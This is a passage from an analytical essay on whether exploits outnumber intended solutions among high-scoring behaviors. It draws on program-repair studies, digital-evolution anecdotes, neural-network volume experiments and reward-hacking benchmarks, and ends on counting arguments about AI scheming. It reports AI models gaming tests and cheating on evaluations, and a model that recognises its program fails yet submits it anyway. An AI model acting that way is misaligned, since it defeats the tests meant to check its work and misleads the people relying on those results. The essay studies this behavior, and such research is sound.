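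That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the other 362 tasks were not audited, but it is probably well below 59.4 percent because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were difficult for models.

When tests reject correct patches, wrong patches make up a larger share of those that pass, even if their number stays the same. Suppose a model writes 180 correct patches and 20 wrong ones that pass the tests. If the tests accept all the correct patches, 10 percent of the passing patches are wrong. If the tests reject half of the correct patches, the share rises to about 18 percent.

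Adding tests can make the count less accurate, because the new tests may reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked their strengthened tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent figure. In a more extreme example from Wu and colleagues, researchers used generated tests to filter patches. At best, 47.8 percent of the patches that passed were successful by the benchmark's standard, but the filter had rejected four fifths of the successful ones.

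### Test strength, search space and base distribution

The share of passing patches that are wrong varies from about 8 percent to over 99 percent across these studies. The tests, the set of possible patches and the probability of proposing each patch all affect this share. Studies usually differ in all three, but a few comparisons change only one.

Adding tests while keeping the patches fixed shows the effect of test strength. Yu and colleagues examined 11,041 patches. UTBoost, an earlier method for strengthening SWE-bench's tests, rejected 105 of them, or about 1 percent, while Yu and colleagues' own method rejected almost 20 percent. Long and Rinard report that for GenProg, an older repair system, at most two extra tests per bug were enough to eliminate all the patches except the five correct ones.

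Long and Rinard compared 16 search spaces, varying the range of edits while keeping the tests the same. The baseline space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them. The largest space contained correct patches for all 24 bugs, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 6. That patch was wrong for 11 bugs, and Prophet found no passing patch in time for the other 7.

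Narrowing the search space can make successful patches easier to find. ClearView, a system for fixing security vulnerabilities, learns rules that a program follows during normal operation and considers only patches that restore a broken rule. In a test on ten Firefox vulnerabilities, it fixed nine after trying at most three patches for each. The first patch worked for five of them.

SPR and Prophet use the same tests and consider the same patches, so comparing them isolates the effect of search order. With the baseline search space, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 of the 19 bugs, and Prophet's was correct for 15. If either system had picked at random from the passing patches it found for each bug, it would have picked a correct one for only about seven bugs on average. For the libtiff bug where SPR found 2,003 passing patches, the only correct one came third. Prophet found 1,703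 passing patches for the same bug, and the correct one came first.

This is strong evidence that a search can often find an intended solution even when exploits vastly outnumber it. The language-model results also support this. A language model can write any patch that SPR can, so for the same bug and tests, it can write all of SPR's wrong passing patches and a great many others. If most of its passing patches are still correct, that is because it puts much more of its probability on correct patches, not because wrong ones are rare.

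SPR is harder to compare with language models than with Prophet, because the bugs and tests differ. The models also receive a written description of each issue, and Aleithan and colleagues found that this description included the complete solution in 32.67 percent of the cases they analyzed. Even if SPR and a language model were given the same bugs, tests and descriptions, the language model would have more information to work with, because SPR cannot use the descriptions.

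## What the classic toy cases show about numbers

Researchers could calculate the share of exploits in the repair studies because they kept the correct passing patches as well as the incorrect ones. The best-known examples of specification gaming come from games, simulators and evolution experiments, where almost nobody has kept such a record. Each example shows that a search found an exploit, but what we can infer from it about the number of exploits depends partly on how people heard of it.

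### The catalogues

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of digital evolution, a field in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and the fittest have the most offspring. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, selecting for surprise whether or not the surprise was an exploit. In one anecdote, researchers gave the repair system GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. Two of the collection's four categories contain results that the experimenters welcomed, one for solutions that exceeded their expectations and the other for behavior that resembled biology.

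The list introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* merged several older lists and took submissions through an online form. By April 2020 it held around 60 examples, including the CoastRunners boat. Because the list includes only clear hacks, it excludes agents that do their task as intended, however common they are.

The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026), presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or coerce people, and it is not meant to list every known case.

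None of the catalogues records how many tasks or training runs went as intended, so none gives a rate of exploits. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behavior is commonplace in modern AI, and Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming common. They may well be right, and the impressions of experienced researchers are worth something. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but that would measure surprises per researcher, not the share of exploits among high-scoring behaviors.

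### Three explanations for the same exploit

Suppose a team trains an agent once and it learns to use an exploit. Exploits could be numerous, few but easy to reach, or few but higher-scoring than any other behavior. Depending on the exact numbers, all three explanations could make this result equally likely.

| Explanation | Exploits' share of the high-scoring set | How the search chooses from that set | Chance of ending on an exploit |
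|---|---|---|---|
| Numerous | 90% | All behaviors equally likely | 90% |
| Few but easy to reach | 1% | Any given exploit is 900 times as likely as any given intended solution | 90% |
| Few but highest-scoring | 1% | Draws 230 behaviors at random and keeps the best | 90% |

By Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. Here the observation is equally probable under all three explanations, so someone who was undecided among them before the run should still be undecided afterward.

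The exploit does count against the possibility that exploits are few and are neither easier to reach nor higher-scoring than intended solutions. In that case, a run would have a 1 percent chance of ending on an exploit, so seeing one favors the "numerous" explanation over this one by a factor of 90. But this assumes that the team would have reported the run whatever happened. If researchers make 300 runs and report only exploits, they will have at least one to report 95 percent of the time, even if the chance per run is 1 percent. The factor of 90 then shrinks to about 1.05. The catalogues presumably draw on far more than 300 runs, which would bring the factor even closer to 1.

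The results of a repair are more informative, because a new exploit is more likely to turn up if there are many. Lehman and colleagues include both successful and failed repairs. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to walk, but they grew tall and covered ground by falling over. He stopped this by letting them settle before measuring their speed. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first measured the height of their center of gravity, which some raised by growing into static towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced a tall creature that kicked its foot into the air and fell head first.

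William Punch and a group of physicists were less successful when they used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. After the physicists ruled this out, it found an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Counting repairs is still a poor way to count exploits. One repair may remove a single behavior or millions of near-duplicates, and people are probably more likely to report a series of failed repairs than one that worked.

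### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character scores points by hopping around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. The algorithm starts with random weights, makes 798 slightly altered copies of the network and plays one episode with each. It then moves the weights toward those of the 50 best copies and repeats.

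One of the resulting agents completes the first level and then jumps around, apparently at random. For unknown reasons, the game doesn't advance to the next level. The platforms blink, and the agent collects close to a million points. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000.

The search did not find this famous exploit reliably. After the full training time, the three runs with these settings averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. Only the first average is high enough to suggest that the network exploited the bug. Even the network that exploited the bug got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, depending on how the game began. Three runs of a related algorithm from OpenAI averaged between 4,300 and 12,775 points.

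This count is of training runs, so it weights each behavior by how often this algorithm ends on it. One run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. This limited evidence suggests that the exploit is hard to find but that no other behavior can match its score. With a threshold of 20,000 points, the high-scoring set contains only the run that found the bug, while a threshold of 4,000 includes all six runs.

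Chrabaszcz and colleagues also describe an agent that repeatedly jumps off the platform when an enemy is beside it, so that the enemy follows and dies. They say the agent loses a life but earns enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, whose coauthors include Chrabaszcz, instead attribute the trick to a bug that keeps the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is correct, the agent is playing by the rules, though it never finishes the level. Neither group reports in how many runs the agent learned the trick.

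Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose eight Atari games to represent different levels of difficulty, so the games are a fairer sample of tasks than a catalogue of exploits. They report a bug only in Q*bert. In most Seaquest runs, the agent learned to dive to the seabed and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out, which is bad play rather than an exploit. The best Breakout agent learned to send the ball through a hole at the side of the wall, as strong agents trained by other methods do. In Alien, the agent made itself invincible and waited where new enemies appear, collecting points for killing them, which could count as a second exploit. Either way, clear exploits are in the minority, but eight games is a small sample, and their scores were meant to reward good play.

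### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers got the reverse. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

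The teams developed six strategies in turn, beginning with running and chasing. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps away and lock them. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the fort. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

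Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the unwanted behaviors that exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Some hiders also ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

The measured amount of training before each strategy appeared is evidence about reachability. Four ordinary strategies appeared before box surfing, which took more than three times as long as ramp defense. If exploits had been both numerous and no harder to reach than ordinary play, one would probably have taken over earlier. However, the seekers had little reason to surf while they could still use the ramps normally. That explains why they didn't surf during the first 110 million episodes, but not why they took another 270 million to learn it once it would have helped.

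The result also depended on the environment. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions with different amounts of randomness, and only three produced all six stages. The other four produced only two or four, so the agents never reached box surfing. A team that stopped training after 200 million episodes would also have missed it.

In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but before the seekers could move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. Similar behavior appeared with every version of the penalty for approaching the walls that the researchers tried, and the large fort never appeared. Baker and colleagues did not foresee this solution, but they call it "extremely efficient and effective". If they would accept it as protecting the food, it counts as an intended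 solution.

### Gaits of a six-legged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking so that it could switch gaits if it broke a leg. Each gait is a setting of 36 numbers that control the joints. The researchers classified gaits by the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5^6, or 15,625, types. Their algorithm altered existing gaits in simulation and kept the fastest one it found of each type. After 40 million evaluations, it had found gaits of about 13,000 types, or roughly 83 percent.

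One of the types requires that no foot ever touch the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this was impossible until they watched the video, in which the robot had flipped over and was walking on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues count the elbow gait as valid because the task was to find a fast gait for every pattern of foot contact. A team that needed the robot's camera to stay upright might reject it. If they rejected only that gait, about 1 in 13,000 gaits would be an exploit. Some other gaits with very little foot contact may be similar, but nobody has reported how many.

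This counts each behavior type once. It shows that a simple goal such as walking quickly can have thousands of distinct solutions that designers would probably accept. It doesn't give the share of exploits among high-scoring settings of the 36 numbers, because Cully and colleagues kept only one gait per type. The map also includes slow gaits when the search found nothing faster of the same type, so it isn't a high-scoring set in the usual sense.

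### Random network weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, came closer to measuring a high-scoring set without any search. For each of five standard control tasks and several small network designs, they drew the weights of 10,000 networks at random from a normal distribution and tested each network over 20 episodes. They define a task's difficulty by the probability that random weights give an acceptable solution.

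In CartPole, a network has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the score is the number of steps it manages, up to 200. More than 3 percent of the simplest networks solved the task by averaging above 195. Oller and colleagues didn't sort the 300 or so high scorers into intended solutions and exploits, but it is hard to see how a network could score that well without balancing the pole, so presumably nearly all were intended. This suggests that exploits aren't the majority in CartPole, but the score there measures almost everything the designers want.

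In another task, MountainCarContinuous, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. It earns 100 points at the top and loses points for using the engine, so a car that barely moves scores about zero. Among 10,000 networks with no hidden layers, the best average score was about zero. If high-scoring means the top 0.1 percent, then all the high-scoring cars seem to stay put. With two hidden layers of four units each, the top 0.1 percent averaged at least 73.5, which is possible only if they usually reached the top. A small change in the network's design can therefore reduce the share of unintended solutions from nearly all to almost none, even when the task and reward stay the same.

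Even a minor design choice made a difference. When Oller and colleagues added bias units, which give each neuron a constant input, the cutoff for the top 0.1 percent in the larger networks fell back to about zero. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one hardly changed the results. This gives some support to the idea that natural measures tend to agree, but only once the network design is fixed.

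One anecdote in Lehman and colleagues' collection compares how much of the space of possible controllers two solutions occupy. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. A well-known design does this by steering slightly left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun toward the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that an "extremely large" part of the space produced spinning, while the well-known design needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. The unexpected solution was therefore far more numerous, but it was not an exploit, because the robots did reach the light. Spinning also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots.

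### Breadth across tasks and missing successes

A reader could find the collections persuasive as a whole even if no single case shows much. The exploits come from different algorithms and from tasks as varied as walking creatures, sorting programs, lens design, aircraft braking and Atari games. It would be a strange coincidence if the exploit in each task were rare and the search found it anyway.

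This argument shows that exploits are not peculiar to one simulator, but their general cause need not be that they are numerous. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome, which would make exploits easier to reach across many tasks even if there were few of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a mixture of causes. When a designer forgets a criterion, the specification becomes too broad, so more behaviors satisfy it, and it also becomes potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution. They point out that the designers of the Lego task would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one.

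The argument from breadth relies on anecdotes, which leave out both intended solutions and many exploits. Nobody submits an anecdote about a robot that learned to walk as intended. But researchers who discover an exploit often just fix the bug and run the experiment again, and Lehman and colleagues note that scientific papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones.

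These omissions bias the apparent rate in opposite directions by unknown amounts. Suppose Krakovna's 60 examples came from 10,000 tasks. If people reported half of all exploits, about 1.2 percent of the tasks had one, but if they reported one in a hundred, 60 percent did. Even the correct rate would measure how often searches end on exploits, not how many of the high-scoring behaviors are exploits.

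### How to count exploits in a toy case

Researchers could settle the question for a particular toy task by sampling behaviors from a base distribution, such as random weights in a given network, and counting the intended and unintended solutions among the high scorers. They would first need to choose a score threshold and write down what the designers would accept. Several judges would then label videos of the high scorers without knowing the exact scores or what the researchers expect to find.

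About 300 high scorers would be enough to estimate the share of exploits to within 6 percentage points. In CartPole, finding that many takes about 10,000 random networks, which Oller and colleagues tested in just over three minutes on a 32-core machine. Tasks where high scores are rarer need more networks. If 1 network in 1,000 passed the threshold in Acrobot, where the goal is to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, finding 300 high scorers would require testing about 300,000 networks, which would take the same machine about five days. Watching videos of the high scorers to identify exploits would probably take more work than running the tests.

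Random sampling is less practical for Q*bert, because a network with 1.7 million random weights will rarely play well. Researchers could instead count the results of many separate training runs, but this would measure what a particular search finds, not what the high-scoring set contains. Each run by Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 400 processors for ten hours, so 300 runs would take 1.2 million processor-hours.

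CoastRunners and Q*bert are poor choices for a first study because people picked them out after agents had found exploits in them. The abundance claim is about most proxy objectives, so a test of it should draw tasks at random from a benchmark before anyone knows which ones have exploits.

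## Whether search finds what is most numerous

The argument's third premise is that search picks each kind of high-scoring behavior roughly in proportion to how many there are of that kind. Counting behaviors predicts what a search will find only if this premise holds. It failed in program repair, where Prophet's learned ranking put correct patches first about twice as often as their numbers would predict. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the search method.

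A search that draws behaviors uniformly at random and keeps the first one that scores high enough is, by definition, most likely to find the most numerous kind of high-scoring behavior. If high scores are rare, the search takes a long time, but its odds of ending on an exploit don't change. Practical systems don't search this way because on most tasks they would never finish.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

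Evolution and reinforcement learning build on whatever has scored well so far, so partial rewards affect where they end up. Suppose a search moves along a track of 1,000 cells. Cells 496 to 505 earn full marks through an intended solution and cells 911 to 1,000 through an exploit, so exploits are 90 of the 100 high scorers. Cell 910 scores zero, and the scores of the remaining cells rise gradually toward the intended cells.

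The search starts in a random cell and moves to the better neighboring cell until neither neighbor is better. It ends on an intended solution if it starts in any of the first 909 cells, and on an exploit if it starts in any of the last 91. It therefore finds an intended solution 91 percent of the time, even though exploits outnumber intended solutions by nine to one. If every run starts in cell 910 instead, the search always ends on an exploit.

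The number of solutions of each kind still influences evolution somewhat, because mutated offspring survive more often in a broad region of good solutions. If half of one solution's offspring score well and only a tenth of another's do, the first lineage initially grows five times as fast per generation. This could partly explain why Watson and Ficici's robots evolved to spin toward the light, since spinning occupied so much of the space of controllers.

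Reinforcement learning can make a behavior common even if there is only one version of it. Suppose an agent uses a single exploit in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and otherwise tries the task honestly. The exploit always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. If each round of training scales the frequency of each strategy in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of the exploit double every round. The agent uses it in about half of its attempts after 10 rounds and in 99.9 percent after 20.

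This assumes that the agent tries the exploit early. If it makes only 100 attempts per round, there is a 90 percent chance that the first round doesn't include the exploit. If honest attempts have improved enough to pass every time by the time the agent first tries the exploit, the exploit no longer has an advantage. Two runs with the same settings can therefore end differently by chance, as the three Q*bert runs seem to have done.

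### How often training finds each function

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Many settings of the weights produce the same *function*, meaning the same output for every input. If a function needs only a few of the network's units, the weights of the other units are largely free to vary, so far more settings produce it than produce a function that needs every unit. A search that was equally likely to pick any weight setting could therefore still strongly favor some functions over others.

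Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether a function's share of the possible weight settings predicts how often training finds it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each weight adjustment from a small batch of examples. They trained the network a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly.

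They identified each trained network's function by how it labeled 100 further images. These images can be labeled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways, and they argue that a network this large could produce any of these labelings while still fitting the training data. Almost all of these functions are useless. More than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about 1 in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong.

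If SGD were equally likely to find any of these functions, the trained networks would do no better than a coin toss on new images. In fact, they got only 1.88 percent of them wrong on average. (Critics of counting arguments about scheming have built a parody on this, in which the same reasoning "proves" that neural networks never generalize.)

Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often each function would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only settings that fit the training data. Sampling directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Functions drawn this way had an average error of 1.61 percent, slightly lower than SGD's. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that turned up under both made up 97.7 percent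 of SGD's results and 99.96 percent of the random draws.

A network can pass the training test whatever it does with the 100 images, so each image works like an unchecked requirement. The chance of a mistake varied a lot between images, but mistakes on different images were roughly independent. If they were fully independent, an average error of 1.88 percent would mean that at least 88 percent of the trained networks made three or fewer mistakes. If designers would accept up to three mistakes, intended solutions make up about 1 in 10^25 of the high-scoring set when every function counts equally, and about 88 percent when functions are weighted by how often training finds them.

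The results were similar for film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of SGD. On the radar data, the SGD variant used for training had an average error of 4.59 percent, slightly better than the 5.41 percent for random sampling.

These experiments used only two-class tasks and small test sets, and they relied on a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks exactly but real ones only approximately. Training never produced functions with many mistakes, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD is as unlikely to find them as random drawing is.

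### Guess-and-check experiments

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the Gaussian approximation with a guess-and-check method, which drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly. A talk on the same work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, gives the details. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn from between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs), given between 2 and 32 training examples. The researchers then tested the network on 10,000 other examples.

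Bad solutions were available, since LeNet could fit all its training examples while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Wider networks did better still.

The match holds only for networks with the same training loss, a finer score that also reflects how confidently a network answers. When Chiang and colleagues ignored the loss, SGD did much better, because most of the guessed networks had relatively high losses. SGD therefore mattered because it reached lower losses, where both guessed and SGD-trained networks were better. The opposite happens with a proxy whose highest scorers are mostly exploits.

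The small training sets are a more serious limit. If every way of labeling 32 images were equally likely, a random network would fit them only about once in 4 billion guesses. For larger training sets, the researchers used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time. These gave similar accuracy, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't directly support an explanation based on volume, the amount of weight space each kind of solution occupies. They left open whether the effect of volume persists with large amounts of data.

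*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes what the experiment shows about the loss. It reports that the result holds with a different loss function but disappears with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Bad solutions with low loss exist in ordinary networks too, but random weights rarely produce them. The preference therefore comes from how an architecture turns weights into functions, so knowing only the task and the score isn't enough to predict which solutions many weight settings will produce.

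### Measuring and explaining the volumes

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate these volumes in networks too large for guessing. The method starts from a trained network, measures how far the weights can move in many random directions before the network's behavior changes noticeably, and combines these distances into an estimate of the surrounding region's volume. A plain average over random directions usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few rare directions contain most of it. Scherlis and Belrose corrected for this by sampling more often from directions where behavior changes slowly.

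For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that random starting weights would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Random guessing therefore won't find a language model, but volume can still affect which model training finds, because its effect depends on the ratio between the regions' volumes. If another region's exponent were 1 percent smaller, that region would be 10^3,600,000 times as large.

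Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks, which fit their training data but did badly on new data, occupied smaller regions of weight space, as we would expect if volume explains why training usually finds networks that generalize. They doubt the strongest version of this idea, in which training picks weight settings exactly in proportion to their starting probability and how well they fit the data. SGD would need an unrealistically long time to sample this way, and it doesn't sample evenly within a low-loss region. They think it more reasonable that training ends in each region roughly in proportion to the region's total volume.

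Comparing single regions can be misleading, however. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions can have a large total volume. A million small exploit regions could together outweigh one large intended region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also reports that explanations based on volume can fail when there is little training data.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) show mathematically why good solutions can have so much volume. They consider a network of width W (units per layer) and depth D (number of layers), with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n training examples. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could reproduce the correct labels.

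The main idea is easiest to see in a simplified version, based on earlier work by Buzaglo and colleagues, where each weight has only q possible values. Each layer of the large network has about W² weights. To place the small network inside it, only the roughly wW weights leading into the small network's units need particular values, and the rest can be anything. At least about 1 in q^(wWD) settings therefore computes the correct function. A setting that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all n examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Correct settings therefore outnumber those with error ε or more once

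εn > wWD log q.

If w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wWD is 100,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The number of examples needed grows with wWD, the smaller figure.

With continuous weights, a solution that needs exact weight values has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that the small network still works when its weights vary slightly. In general, this requirement multiplies the number of examples needed by about d. When they also allow some training labels to be wrong, their bound on the error grows roughly as the width W times the fraction of wrong labels, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is informative only if fewer than about 1 label in 1,000 is wrong.

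The theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it gives no reason to expect the intended solution rather than a shortcut that works equally well on those inputs. For example, if detecting doctors' ink marks takes a smaller network than recognizing skin disease, the same argument guarantees the shortcut more volume.

Different architectures can favor different shortcuts. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training new activation functions, the formulas that units apply to their inputs, for more than 20 datasets. The best ones for classifying images were nearly the same as those in common use, which favor simple functions. But on spreadsheet-like data, new activation functions that allowed more complex solutions closed the gap between ordinary neural networks and decision trees. In tasks with shortcuts,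 changing the activation function also changed which image features the network learned to use.

The preference for simple solutions can also change during training. In the Bayesian theory that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on, the log odds of a simple solution u over a complex solution v after n examples are approximately

(λ_v − λ_u) log n − n(ℓ_u − ℓ_v),

where λ is a solution's complexity and ℓ is its average loss. If the complexities differ by 2 and the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher, the formula favors the simple solution up to about 1,460 examples and the complex one after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that SGD might behave like a Bayesian learner that sees more data as training continues. If so, a network could settle on a simple but unintended solution for part of training, even when the intended one fits better.

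### What a valid count would have to count

For gradient descent, a valid comparison of exploits with intended solutions would have to count the starting points (initial weights) that lead to each. Mingard and colleagues describe the probability that training finds a function as the size of its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which training ends on that function. Each starting point counts in proportion to its probability. Researchers can estimate the total size of the basins for exploits and for intended solutions by training many times from random initial weights and classifying the results.

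If we weight behaviors by how often a search finds them, premise 3 becomes true by definition and no longer explains anything. A count is useful for prediction only if it can be done without running the search. Mingard and colleagues met this condition by using random weights, which are independent of SGD, and they predicted quite accurately which functions SGD would find.

The evidence on classification therefore supports the premise if the things counted are weight settings, but contradicts it if they are functions. Most informal versions of the abundance claim count something closer to functions, such as ways for a robot to go wrong. In reinforcement learning, even the number of weight settings may be a poor guide to what search finds, because an agent's early behavior determines the data it later learns from.

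### Language models start from human text

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of human writing, rather than from random weights. This base model gives most of its probability to text that people might plausibly write. For a coding task, that text is mostly honest attempts, with some of the shortcuts that programmers take. Later training on instructions or rewards changes these probabilities.

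*ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates a model's tendency to use exploits from the number of exploits available. The benchmark gives coding agents tests that contradict the written task, so no program can both do the task and pass. Exploits therefore make up the entire high-scoring set, whichever model is tested. Models still differ widely in how often they pass. They all face the same tasks and tests, so the number of possible exploits can't explain these differences. The differences must come from how likely each model is to try an exploit and how good it is at making one work.

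If the same tasks had honest solutions, a model that rarely tries exploits would probably have few exploits among its passing solutions, however many exploits were possible. Similarly, in program repair, language models' passing patches were mostly correct, even though an enormous number of wrong patches would also have passed.

Exploits can also change how capable a model appears. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. The gap suggests that many of the model's passes on long tasks were exploits, but not that these tasks allow many different exploits, since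 one trick that works on many tasks could have the same effect.

These results also don't measure how common exploits are in general. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats the cases in another METR report on models exploiting tests as examples from particular tasks and setups, not as estimates of how often frontier models exploit tests.

### Exploit rates during reinforcement learning

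Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked exploit rates throughout reinforcement learning. They trained several open models on about 3,200 programming problems and ran their most detailed experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three deliberate weaknesses. A complete test suite, which didn't count toward the reward, showed whether the models' programs worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests but below 0.1 on the complete ones.

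The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 percent around step 100 of training and then fell to 12 percent. Hacks were rare early on but grew to nearly 65 percent of all programs over the last 60 steps. If a pass also meant a score of at least 0.8, about three quarters of the passing programs were hacks by the end.

A rise like this doesn't show that exploits are numerous. The exploit rate also stayed low and then climbed quickly in the example of the agent with a single exploit. Beigi and colleagues built in only three weaknesses, so their result looks more like reinforcement of a few kinds of exploit than discovery of many. Each kind can still take countless forms as code, which again raises the question of whether to count programs or kinds of exploit.

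When Beigi and colleagues fixed some of the weaknesses, the model shifted to exploiting those that remained. When they switched the reward to the complete tests, it mostly stopped hacking, but it quickly started again once they restored the incomplete tests. This suggests that it had kept what it learned about the tests and did not have to rediscover the exploits.

The model also appears to have become better at finding exploits, not just at repeating them. Beigi and colleagues asked it at different stages of training whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Other language models graded the answers. Its scores on all three rose before hacks became common and helped predict how much it would hack later. In one example, it first treated an exploit as a legitimate solution, but later in training it acknowledged that the program didn't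 solve the problem and submitted it anyway.

Researchers could estimate how much of a rise in hacking comes from a few exploits by sorting the hacks at each stage of training into kinds. If one or two kinds account for nearly all of the rise, training is mainly reinforcing a few exploits.

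## Counting arguments about scheming and power-seeking

Several well-known arguments about dangerous AI have the same form as the argument about exploits, but count goals or minds instead of behaviors. Their claims are that most goals compatible with good training performance would lead an AI system to deceive people, that most goals would lead it to seek power, and that most possible minds would not care about human welfare. Critics have examined these arguments much more closely than the abundance claim, and some of their objections also apply to the argument about exploits.

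### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether advanced AI systems that perform well in training will do so in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He assumes that the model pursues goals and understands its own training process. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects during an *episode*, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Four kinds of model could then earn high reward:

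- a model that wants gold coins in the episode
- a model that wants something else that almost always comes with those coins
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something in the longer run, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because doing well in training helps it gain power later.

The strict version of the counting argument runs as follows:

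1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to do well in training.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, training will produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that doing well in training is a good way to gain power, which Carlsmith isn't sure is true. Training might keep changing the model's goals no matter how well it performs, and the model might never get a chance to act on them. If scheming is worthwhile only for models with particular kinds of long-term goals, there are fewer schemers to count.

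Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version, because its last step works only if training is about equally likely to select any of the high-reward models. A resident who prefers Mexican food may still eat it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

Carlsmith also shows that a large ratio may matter little. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals in contention, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. However, a step helps only if it removes schemer-like goals faster than the others. If both kinds earn the same reward, a step that halves both leaves the ratio at 2^100. He thinks performance might distinguish them, because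 a schemer has to spend effort reasoning about its long-term plans and looking for chances to defect.

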